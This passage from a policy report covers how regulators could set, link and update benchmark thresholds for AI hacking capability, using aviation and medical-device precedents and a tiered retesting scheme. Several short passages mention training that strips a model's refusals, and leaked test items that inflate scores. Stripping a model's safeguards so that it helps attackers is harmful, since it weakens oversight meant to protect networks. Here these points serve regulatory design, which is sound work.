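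A regulator can use item response theory to convert a threshold even if no model scores near it. On the logistic curve used earlier to explain saturation, a model's chance of solving an item depends on its ability minus the item's difficulty. If the regulator wants reviews to begin at an ability of 1, a model at that level has an expected score of 73% on items of difficulty 0 and 27% on items of difficulty 2. A threshold of 73% on the easier test is therefore as strict as one of 27% on the harder test. For a test with half its items at each difficulty, the equivalent threshold is 50%.

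To use this method, the maintainer needs to know how much harder the new items are. The ability scale has no natural zero, so the maintainer has to link the two versions, usually with anchor items, which appear in both.

Suppose the maintainer keeps 20 old tasks, with an average difficulty of 0, as anchors in the new version. It runs a group of current models on the whole test and re-estimates every task's difficulty, with zero set at the models' average ability. The anchors now average −1.5 and the new tasks 0.5. Since the anchors haven't changed, the maintainer adds 1.5 to every difficulty. This returns the anchors to 0 and puts the new tasks at 2, so a threshold of 73% on the old tasks becomes 27% on the new ones. The maintainer can estimate the difficulties with the mixed models that Keller and colleagues recommend.

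The result depends on how many anchors there are and how consistent they are. If the difficulty of individual anchors shifts by about 0.5 in either direction, 20 anchors give a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points on the new threshold. With five anchors, the error doubles. A maintainer that replaces tasks in small batches has plenty of anchors to choose from.

Leaked anchors bias the link. If developers have trained on the 20 old tasks, current models will find them easier, and their average difficulty might be estimated at −2 instead of −1.5. The maintainer would then add 2 instead of 1.5 and place the new tasks at a difficulty of 2.5. The converted threshold would be 18% instead of 27%, and reviews would begin at an ability of 0.5. If the test triggers reviews, the regulator would end up reviewing models it didn't mean to examine. If the test is for approval, weaker products would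 pass.

If only a few anchors have leaked, they will have become much easier than the others, so the maintainer can spot and drop them. If all of them have leaked to a similar extent, they will have become easier by similar amounts, and comparing them won't reveal the leak. The best protection is to calculate the link with stored reference models whose training data predates the anchors.

### Models with uneven skills

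A single ability scale works if the models that are better at one kind of task are also better at the others. Suppose version 1 of the benchmark has 80 tasks on attacking websites and 20 on finding flaws in compiled programs, and version 2 has 40 and 60. Model A is a specialist in websites, while Model B is equally good at both:

| | Website tasks solved | Program tasks solved | Version 1 score | Version 2 score |
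|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 68% | 44% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under a threshold of 60% on version 1, the regulator reviews model A but not model B. No threshold on version 2 can reproduce that result, because any threshold low enough to include A also includes B. Better statistics can't fix this, because the two versions measure different mixtures of skills. The maintainer has to keep the mixture constant or set a separate threshold for each skill.

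### The principal-components proposal for the EU

A threshold can also outlast individual benchmarks if it is set on a score that combines several. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) designed such a score for the AI Act in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

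Their method is principal components analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. They first ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), the most difficult level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). They then rescaled each benchmark so that all four had the same average and spread, and calculated the weights. With scores expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, the result was:

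score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

This first component accounted for 69% of the variation between models. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the regulator later replaced a benchmark, it would recalculate the weights, run GPT-4o on the new set, and use its score as the new threshold. This resembles the appliance formula applied to a sample of one borderline product, so an atypical reference model would badly distort the new threshold.

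The choice of reference model also matters far more than the weights. Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's score, but only two reach the score of o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Principal components analysis can't determine which threshold is right, and the study leaves that decision to the regulator.

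Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by altering the data and checking how much the ranking of models changed. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Removing any one benchmark gave a tau of 0.91 to 0.93. Removing two gave 0.80 to 0.88, so at least 90% of all pairs of models stayed in the same order. The ranking also changed fairly little when they added random errors to the scores.

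A stable ranking is reassuring, but small score differences can still decide whether the few models near a legal threshold fall above or below it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and could have closed the gap by answering about three more of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Some of the data is also wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer. The results table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on the hardest mathematics problems and GPT-4o at 48%. The 73% may be one of the missing values that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated. They describe the work as a proof of concept with known failures, and a regulator would need to repeat it with much better testing.

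Testing every model on every benchmark would be wasteful, so the proposal tests models in three steps. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would fall outside the class without further tests. The rest would answer the science and mathematics questions, and only those that do well enough would take the expensive tests of longer programming tasks. This would spare many small developers further testing, but it could also exempt a specialist model that is very good at hacking and mediocre at general knowledge.

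The benchmarks in the proposal have quickly become outdated. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that HumanEval had saturated by May 2025 and that MMLU-Pro had nearly done so. They recommended a subset of SWE-bench Verified for the final step, but OpenAI withdrew its support for that benchmark four months after the JRC published the study. Their rule may remove benchmarks too slowly, because it requires the three best models to score within 1 percentage point of the maximum. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each of the three models could miss at most one.

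Saturation also affects the combined score. A model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90, and the best model in the table already scored 3.11. Near the maximum, a large gain in ability adds little to the score. The study recommends updating the benchmarks, threshold and test conditions every six months, which would help only if the Commission could complete each update in time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

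The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, handles saturation better because it uses a logistic curve instead of a weighted sum. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds one element to the curve used for anchor items, a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well within a narrow range of capability, while WeirdML separates them less sharply over a wider range.

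Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a 90% range for each model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but the index still works because models with scores on several benchmarks link them, much as anchor items link two versions of a test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Overview* now lists 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI controls the index.

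Ho, Denain and colleagues checked the capability estimates against time horizons from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. AISI uses the same kind of measure for hacking tasks. The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both figures and tested it on the rest. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA-Diamond alone. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models.

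This is decent evidence that the index measures something beyond its own benchmarks. It doesn't show that the index measures danger, since a time horizon is another measure of capability. Faults in the component benchmarks also affect the index, including errors in answer keys and differences in how testers ran the models.

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. An old benchmark is still useful in the index because it separates weaker models and connects them to newer ones. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks yet, so the difficulty of those benchmarks is uncertain, and Ho, Denain and colleagues think their estimates of it are probably too high.

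A single index can also hide differences between models. Anthropic's models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, but worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Google's models tended to show the reverse pattern. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an extension that gives each model four abilities instead of one. It also includes human test-takers, who easily solve some benchmarks that are hard for AI models. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. A rule about hacking would need a similarly specialized index, because a general one could miss a model that is unusually strong at hacking.

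Anthropic has an internal version of the scale with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones because the two datasets overlap too little. A developer therefore couldn't simply calculate its own index and compare it with a legal threshold.

A regulator that adopted such an index would also have to decide when to recalculate it. Each recalculation uses all the data, so a model's score could move from 149 to 151 because other models took a new test. For legal purposes, the regulator would do better to fix the difficulties and slopes for a set period, and to publish the effect on existing models before each update.

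### Antibiotics: the same result with a different meaning

Hospital laboratories test bacteria by growing them in increasing concentrations of an antibiotic and recording the lowest concentration that stops growth. If that concentration is at or below a threshold called a breakpoint, the laboratory reports the bacteria to the doctor as "susceptible", meaning that the usual dose is likely to work. Expert committees sometimes move a breakpoint even though the test itself has not changed.

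In 2010 the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, a private standards body, lowered the breakpoint of meropenem for a large family of gut bacteria from 4 micrograms per milliliter to 1. Meropenem is an antibiotic that doctors often hold in reserve. Bacteria that make enzymes to destroy such drugs were spreading, and some of them still counted as susceptible under the old breakpoint. Studies of drug levels in patients also suggested that normal doses were too weak for bacteria near that breakpoint. The change moved a strain with a result of 2 micrograms per milliliter from "susceptible" to "intermediate", though the strain and the test were the same as before.

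Breakpoints can also rise. In 2008 the institute raised the penicillin breakpoint for pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, from 0.06 to 2 micrograms for patients who get the drug intravenously and don't have meningitis. High doses had cured many infections that laboratories had classed as less than susceptible. The institute kept the breakpoint at 0.06 for meningitis because less of the drug reaches the fluid around the brain. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested samples from patients without meningitis, 75% were susceptible under the old breakpoint and 93% under the new one.

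Until 2016, FDA-recognized breakpoints were in each drug's label, and manufacturers had to update the labels one at a time. That year, Congress added Section 511A to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, letting the FDA list breakpoints on a public website instead. The agency must check at least every six months for new values from standards bodies and decide whether to recognize them.

Many laboratories keep using an old breakpoint after the official value changes. The College of American Pathologists surveyed 1,490 laboratories and reported in 2022 that between 38% and 71% of those in the US were using obsolete breakpoints, depending on the drug. More than half of the laboratories with old values had no plans to update them. The most common reason was a problem with the manufacturer of their testing equipment, which often has breakpoints built into its software. Since January 2024,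 the college has required the laboratories it accredits to adopt new breakpoints within three years.

AI testers could likewise keep using an outdated threshold if a commercial harness has it built in, or if a purchasing office copies it into its standard contract. The regulator can prevent some of this by publishing one current threshold online and requiring test reports to give the raw score as well as the verdict. Anyone can then apply the new threshold to an old result.

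### Moving an AI threshold when the risk changes

A simple calculation shows how the same reasoning might apply to a hacking test. Suppose that attackers use a model for 1,000 attempted intrusions a year, that its benchmark score is also its success rate against undefended networks, and that defenders block half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The number of successful intrusions is

attempts × score × (1 − share blocked)

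At a score of 60%, this gives 300 intrusions. If the regulator chose its threshold because it considered 300 the most it would accept without a review, changes in defenses and use would move the threshold as follows:

| Situation | Attempts | Share blocked | Score that gives 300 intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1,000 | 50% | 60% |
| Better defenses | 1,000 | 60% | 75% |
| More attackers | 2,000 | 50% | 30% |
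| Both changes | 2,000 | 60% | 38% |

Better defenses alone would justify a higher threshold. But if models also become so cheap that twice as many people use them for attacks, the threshold should fall.

Real figures would be much less certain. Attackers don't report how often they try, and success on practice machines may not carry over to real networks. Doctors can see whether patients recover, so committees that set breakpoints have far better evidence than an AI regulator would. The calculation is still useful because it makes officials state which fact has changed and by how much.

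Changes in tools are a harder case because they let people do more with a model than an unchanged test measures. In the hypothetical dispute over the 50-command limit, a model scored 48% with the limit and 71% in the setup customers would use. On the logistic scale, the extra tools added about 1 unit of ability. If every model gained that much, a regulator could keep the old test and lower its threshold from 60% to 36%. But newer models tend to gain more from extra resources than older ones, so one correction won't fit them all. The regulator should therefore change the test conditions and then link the new version to the old one.

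One test could also have several thresholds, like the two breakpoints for penicillin. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and block customers. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and others can train the model to stop refusing requests. A regulator could reasonably begin reviews at a lower score for models with public weights.

### The dispute over the EU's compute threshold

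The European Union's 10^25 threshold applies to training compute, not a benchmark score, but the argument about it is of the same kind. People disagree about what 10^25 operations now imply, though the way to count them hasn't changed.

Legislators chose the figure in 2023, when only a handful of models were near it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The United States has a parallel dispute over a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that it would burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below the compute of the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

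The wording of the AI Act supports raising the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced" general-purpose models. A model with a hundredth of the leading models' compute will not usually meet that definition. The regulator also has less attention to give each model if the class includes dozens of ordinary ones.

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. But Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about the dangers of AI, also supports revising the threshold, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption.

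A fixed number, however, is predictable, and a company that has already built its compliance program around 10^25 would lose part of that investment if the threshold changed. A higher threshold would also exempt models more capable than those the legislators had in mind. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, or about 216 over three years. A model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 might therefore match one that would have needed about 2 × 10^27 with the methods of 2023.

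That estimate is very uncertain, because the annual factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. At a factor of 2, the 2026 model would match one trained with only 8 × 10^25 operations in 2023. Still, at almost any rate of improvement, a rule aimed at a fixed level of danger would now need a threshold below 10^25.

The legal case for a higher threshold is therefore stronger than the safety case. A sensible compromise would be to keep requiring developers to notify the Commission at 10^25, and to use benchmarks to exempt weaker models from the heavier duties. Article 52 of the act already lets a provider argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission could publish which test results it would accept as evidence, perhaps starting with inexpensive tests like those in the JRC study. It would need separate tests for dangerous skills such as hacking, since a low general score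 doesn't rule them out.

The Commission can change the figure itself under Article 51(3). It planned to brief member states on this in September 2025, but by April 2026 it had not committed to an update. Its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, and its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Now that enforcement has begun, announcing a timetable for revising the threshold would serve developers better than changing it suddenly.

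## Deciding which new releases must be tested, and under which version

Once a regulator has a current benchmark and threshold, it has to decide which models must be tested. Developers keep changing their models after release, by training them further or giving them new tools, and most of these changes are small. For each change, the regulator has to decide whether the result counts as a new product and, if so, whether to test it with the latest version of the benchmark or the version used for the earlier model.

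If the rules are too lenient, a model can gain a dangerous ability through a dozen updates that each look too small to test. But a developer has to wait for a test result before fixing a bug if the rules are too strict.

### The changed product rule for aircraft

Aircraft makers more often lengthen an existing airplane or give it new engines than design one from scratch. They then ask the FAA to amend the airplane's type certificate, which is the approval of its design. The FAA adopted its changed product rule in 2000 because completely new designs were becoming rarer, as it explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. In a 2013 notice with the same title, the agency recalled that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product.

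The current text of the rule, 14 CFR 21.101, is in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*. By default, a change and the areas it affects must meet the requirements in force on the date of the application. An applicant can use older requirements in three situations:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The FAA finds that the change does not affect a particular area or component.
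- The change affects an area, but meeting the newer requirement would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical.

Even then, the applicant can't use requirements older than those in the airplane's own type certificate. If the current rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the manufacturer to get a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate practically the whole design again.

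A change is automatically significant if it alters the airplane's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. Otherwise the FAA judges the change together with all earlier relevant design changes, so a manufacturer can't avoid the newer requirements by dividing a big change into small ones.

The part about assumptions would work well for AI. In the hypothetical intrusion test, the officials assumed one model working alone with 50 commands. That assumption no longer holds if a developer starts selling the model as a team of copies, even if the weights are identical. To apply such a rule, the regulator must record its assumptions about tools, budgets, safeguards and users when it first tests a model.

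The exception for unaffected areas would work badly for AI models. An engineer can usually show that a new galley doesn't affect an aircraft's landing gear, but a model uses the same weights for every task, and training meant to make it better at programming may also make it better at hacking. A developer shouldn't be able to skip the hacking test by saying that an update wasn't meant to improve hacking. The exception for impractical requirements is also less useful, since rerunning a benchmark costs far less than redesigning a wing.

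### What the 737 MAX reviews found

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same type certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which altered its handling. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings activated it before two crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people.

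The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported on the certification in October 2019. It found that the FAA had not adequately examined how the changes interacted with existing systems and with the crew. FAA technical staff were not fully aware of how MCAS worked. The FAA had also let Boeing keep parts of an older crew-alerting design because full compliance with the newer requirements would have been impractical. The panel recommended evaluating every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including its pilots and mechanics. It also asked for criteria to identify old designs that can't support the latest safety improvements.

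In January 2020, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation was less critical, concluding that certifying the MAX as a completely new type would not necessarily have led to a more rigorous review. This is plausible because a new type certificate would not by itself have corrected Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognize and counter the software's commands. But the criticism that the FAA examined the changes too separately could still be right.

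As of August 2026, the rule's text still did not explicitly require a whole-aircraft evaluation. An AI regulator could easily make a similar mistake by approving a new tool after testing it alone, then approving a larger token budget because the model's weights are unchanged.

### Changes to medical devices

Most medical devices of moderate risk reach the US market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the maker shows its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) before selling a changed version if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in the intended use. The maker first decides whether a change meets these criteria and documents its reasons, which the FDA can inspect later. Under FDA guidance, a software change generally doesn't need a new submission if it is made only to strengthen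 cybersecurity or to restore the device to the specification the FDA cleared.

Makers of AI-enabled devices may want to retrain their software several times a year, and a separate submission each time would be slow. In December 2022 Congress expressly authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker sets out future changes and how it will test them. Under the agency's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then introduce the listed changes without further submissions.

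For example, a maker of software that checks photographs of skin for cancer might plan to retrain it every three months on new photographs from the same kinds of clinic. The plan could require a test on 2,000 photographs that the software has never processed, and permit a release only if it still finds at least 92% of cancers. If the plan covers only adults, the maker would need to file a new submission to extend the software to children.

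FDA's *Antimicrobial Susceptibility Test (AST) System Devices* (2023) applies the idea to machines that test bacteria against antibiotics. Putting a new breakpoint into such a machine ordinarily requires a 510(k). With a plan in place, the maker can instead adopt the FDA-recognized breakpoint and reanalyze the clinical data it submitted earlier. The maker checks that the data include enough resistant bacteria and that the error rates still meet preset limits, then emails the revised label to the agency. The new breakpoint must fall within the range of drug concentrations the FDA has already reviewed.

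An AI regulator can reuse old scores when a new version of the test changes only the threshold, but not when it also raises the token limit, because runs that stopped at 5 million tokens can't show what the model would have done with 50 million.

The FDA's rules also protect against gradual decline. Under the antibiotic guidance, a maker compares an updated device's performance with that of the device the FDA most recently cleared, not with that of its own latest update. If a test allows a loss of 1 percentage point and each update loses exactly that much, every update would pass when compared with the one before it, but the second would fail when compared with the cleared device. A maker that departs from its plan generally needs a new 510(k) before selling the changed device.

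Change plans would be harder to write for general-purpose AI than for a skin-cancer program with a defined use, because a general-purpose model may gain abilities that its developer didn't intend. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the JRC, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) said they knew of no way to calculate in advance the most that further training might change a model's behavior, and doubted that one would appear soon. A developer can still agree with the regulator on which tests it will run after each update, as long as it doesn't treat the plan as evidence that the model will pass.

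### Three definitions of a modified model

The simplest trigger for a new test is the amount of added training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

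The criterion is relative because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same amount of data. It is easy to calculate, at least roughly, since the Commission allows an error of 30% in compute estimates. But the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it, and its *General FAQ* presents that as a benefit for companies that build on existing models.

The one-third criterion doesn't apply to the original provider. The Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life. The provider of a model with systemic risk must still assess its risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. This general duty is sensible but doesn't specify which update requires which test. The guidelines are clearer about a model that the Commission has exempted from the systemic-risk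 class. Its provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the exemption change substantially.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a new transparency report for each "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature, releasing weights or letting customers fine-tune the model, if the change "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk.

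This definition would cover many changes that a compute criterion misses, but it is partly circular, because a developer has to decide that a change needs a risk assessment before it knows whether the change is substantial. The bill would give the under secretary of commerce 180 days to write criteria. Those criteria would also have to address an inconsistency in the bill, which elsewhere counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as substantial modifications when adding up a model's training compute. As written, the bill does not make clear whether a developer must report an update that changes only the weights.

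Pacchiardi and colleagues would measure the change in behavior. Their preferred method tests both models and gives each a profile of ability levels in four cognitive domains. The distance between the profiles is the sum of the differences, ignoring their direction:

distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

If one update raises the first ability by 0.3 and the next raises the second by 0.3, the model's total distance from the original is 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the second update would make it a new model, although neither update exceeds the limit alone. A measure based only on the largest change in any one ability would give 0.3, so the model wouldn't count as new. The study describes the choice of limit as a policy decision and doesn't propose one.

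The alternative method compares individual answers and corrects for chance agreement:

agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two versions of a model both score 80% on a set of four-option questions but choose different options on 10% of them. They would agree on about 65% of the questions by chance, so their 90% agreement rate becomes 0.71 when corrected for chance.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because general-purpose models perform many kinds of task, and a profile depends less on the choice of benchmark. That preference is a weakness for a rule about hacking, because a model could become much better at intrusions while its four broad abilities stayed almost the same. A regulator concerned with one danger should compare performance on tasks related to that danger.

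Further training that removes a model's refusals would be hard to detect from the compute used or from capability profiles. It can take little compute, and it may make the model more willing to help an attacker without making it more capable. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies but leave the details to later work.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

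A developer can also change what its customers can do by adding tools, rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request), loosening a filter or letting the model work for longer. None of these changes requires training the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude better prompting, tools and different ways of sampling answers because these don't alter the underlying model. Their definition of a model is coherent, but attackers use the complete product, including its tools and system prompt.

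The AI Act has a separate definition of substantial modification for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It covers changes that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research center whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses several difficult examples. In one, an employer adjusts the weights in a hiring tool's ranking formula and lowers the score needed for the shortlist. This may change the tool's risks, even though nobody has touched its code or training data.

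In another example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's surgical risk, and a monitoring system on the ward uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first vendor updates its system under an approved change plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system may perform worse even though its vendor has changed nothing. Testing each system alone would miss this, much as the reviews of individual changes to the 737 MAX missed how those changes interacted.

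CERRE also points out that a general-purpose system usually has no initial assessment for an intended purpose, so there is no baseline to compare a change with. An AI regulator would have to create one by recording the conditions of the first full test. The record should identify the exact weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards and token limit. A product name is not enough, as the confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview showed.

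### One model, two changes

Suppose a provider trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which puts it within the scope of both the European rules and the American bill. It scores 52 on the intrusion benchmark, where a score of 60 triggers a government review. A month later the provider updates the weights, using 2 × 10^24 operations, or 1% of the original compute. It then adds a web browser and a debugging tool and raises the token limit from 5 million to 50 million. The scores are:

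| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 52 |
| Updated weights | 54 |
| Updated weights and new tools | 58 |
| Updated weights and larger token limit | 57 |
| Updated weights, new tools and larger token limit | 68 |

The model stays below the threshold with either the tools or the larger limit, but exceeds it with both. It may need many steps to use the debugger properly, so that the tool is of little help until the model has enough tokens. The possible triggers would respond as follows:

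| Trigger | Weight update | Tools and larger token limit |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of training compute | No, and it doesn't apply to the original provider | No, because they add no training |
| "Substantial modification" in the FRONTIER Act | Unclear, probably not | Probably for the tools; less clear for the limit alone |
| Change in capability profile | Measures it, but the change is probably too small | No, because the weights are the same |
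| Broken test assumptions, as in aviation | Probably not, unless earlier updates add up | Yes |

No single trigger for testing reliably catches both changes to a model's weights and changes to the product built around it. The regulator should therefore require some test after any change to the weights, and a full test whenever the product exceeds the conditions of the last full test. It should run the full test on the complete setup that customers will get.

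### A tiered procedure

Some changes need no new test. Storing the weights in another file format or moving the model to different chips doesn't matter if the outputs and speed stay about the same. For the rest, the regulator could use three levels of testing:

| Level | When to use it | Assumed duration |
|---|---|---|
| Short screening set of 40 tasks | Small updates to weights, system prompts or safeguards | One day |
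| Full benchmark | New base model, new tools, a higher token limit, released weights, removal of a major safeguard or a worrying screening result | One week |
| Expert study | A full score near or above the threshold, or signs that the benchmark is no longer valid for the model | Several weeks |

In the expert study, experienced intruders would work with the model on realistic networks to look for abilities that the benchmark misses. The study could be part of the government review.

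The score that sends a model from screening to the full benchmark should be lower than the legal threshold. Suppose a model can solve 65% of tasks like those in the screening set. With a cutoff of 60%, it has about a 20% chance of falling below the cutoff through bad luck, and lowering the cutoff to 50% reduces that chance to about 2%. At the 50% cutoff, a model that can solve only 40% of such tasks has a 13% chance of an unnecessary full test. If its developer released 24 small updates a year, that would mean about three unnecessary tests.

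The regulator should compare each screening result with that of the last model tested on the full benchmark, as the FDA does with cleared devices, and require a full test at least every six months. It also has to replace screening tasks often, since frequent use makes them more likely to leak.

At the $10 per run that AISI reported, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000 in computing. Delay is likely to cost much more. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $200,000, and reviewing a model above the threshold before release would prevent $500 million of expected harm. If a small update has a 1% chance of taking the model over the threshold and screening catches 98% of such cases, screening that delays release by one day would prevent $4.9 million of expected harm, at a delay cost of $200,000.

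Running the full benchmark after every clean screening result would prevent at most another $100,000 of expected harm, but the six extra days would cost $1.2 million. If the new tools and larger token limit have a 30% chance of taking the model over the threshold, however, the cases that screening misses represent $3 million of expected harm, so the full benchmark is worth the delay. With these figures, the full benchmark is worth running for any change with more than a 12% chance of taking the model over the threshold.

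Nobody can estimate the harm or the probabilities that precisely, and a regulator that assumed a tenth of the harm would rarely order a full test after screening found no problems. The calculation also leaves out what users lose while they wait. If an update repairs a security flaw, the developer should be able to release it immediately and submit the model for screening within a few days.

### Choosing the version of the test

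Under the changed product rule, an application to change a large airliner is effective for five years, and one for most other aircraft is effective for three. If the FAA hasn't approved the change by then, the applicant must reapply or choose a later application date, which can make newer requirements apply. Manufacturers need stable requirements because they can't redesign an airplane every time a rule changes. But if each version of an AI benchmark lasted ten months, a five-year guarantee would span six versions.

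An AI developer needs a much shorter guarantee that the test version won't change. The version in force when the developer submits a model could apply, provided that the developer releases the model within 60 days of getting the result. After that, the model would have to be tested under the current version. A submission would count only if the model's weights and tools were final, so a developer couldn't reserve an old version for an unfinished model.

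Screening after a small update should use the same benchmark version as the last full test. Otherwise, a change in the score might come from the benchmark instead of the model. When the regulator introduces a new version, it can create a new baseline by running the last fully tested model on that version once.

A transition period of about four weeks would let tests already under way finish. During that time, developers should have to choose a version before seeing a result from either. The regulator should skip the transition if it is replacing the old version because the tasks leaked or the answer key was badly wrong.

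The FRONTIER Act would require at least 180 days between publishing a change to its coverage thresholds and applying it. Since the bill lets the under secretary raise those thresholds but not lower them, the delay would mostly prolong requirements for developers that the change would exempt. A long notice period makes more sense when a rule becomes stricter and companies need time to comply.

### Models already released

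The European Union gave providers of general-purpose models that were on its market before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines apply that date to a model's entire life and treat a provider's later training as part of the same model, so a model released in July 2025 could keep the 2027 deadline through two years of updates. The guidelines also don't require these providers to retrain old models where they can't repair past actions or recover information about the training data.

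Giving old models extra time for paperwork is reasonable, but exempting their new features from a hacking test would be risky. An AI rule could exempt an old model from testing until its provider adds tools or raises the token limit.

Aviation and medicine both have ways to update already-approved products. The FAA's Part 26 imposes selected safety improvements on existing types of large airliner, and a manufacturer can't use the exceptions in the changed product rule to avoid them. If an older antibiotic-testing machine has no change plan, the FDA lets its maker use a plan cleared for another of the maker's machines, provided the two have the same intended use and technology. The FDA introduced this policy without first asking for comments because doctors urgently needed up-to-date breakpoints.

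Retesting every old AI model whenever the benchmark changes would use up staff time and expose the new tasks. The regulator could retest each developer's most capable available model and any other model that many people still use. It should also retest models that scored just below the threshold if an audit shows that the old version of the benchmark underestimated them. Appliance law lets products that met an old standard remain compliant when only the test changes, but an AI model that passed because of a faulty hacking test is still dangerous.

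These models have already been released, so the rule needs consequences other than a pre-release review. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict the model's tools, lower its token limit or strengthen its filters while the government examines it. None of this works once the weights are public, so the regulator should test open-weight models before release, with generous budgets, good tools and further training to remove refusals. It should also repeat the test as tools improve, to warn network defenders about what attackers can now do.

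## Checking test results against what happens in use

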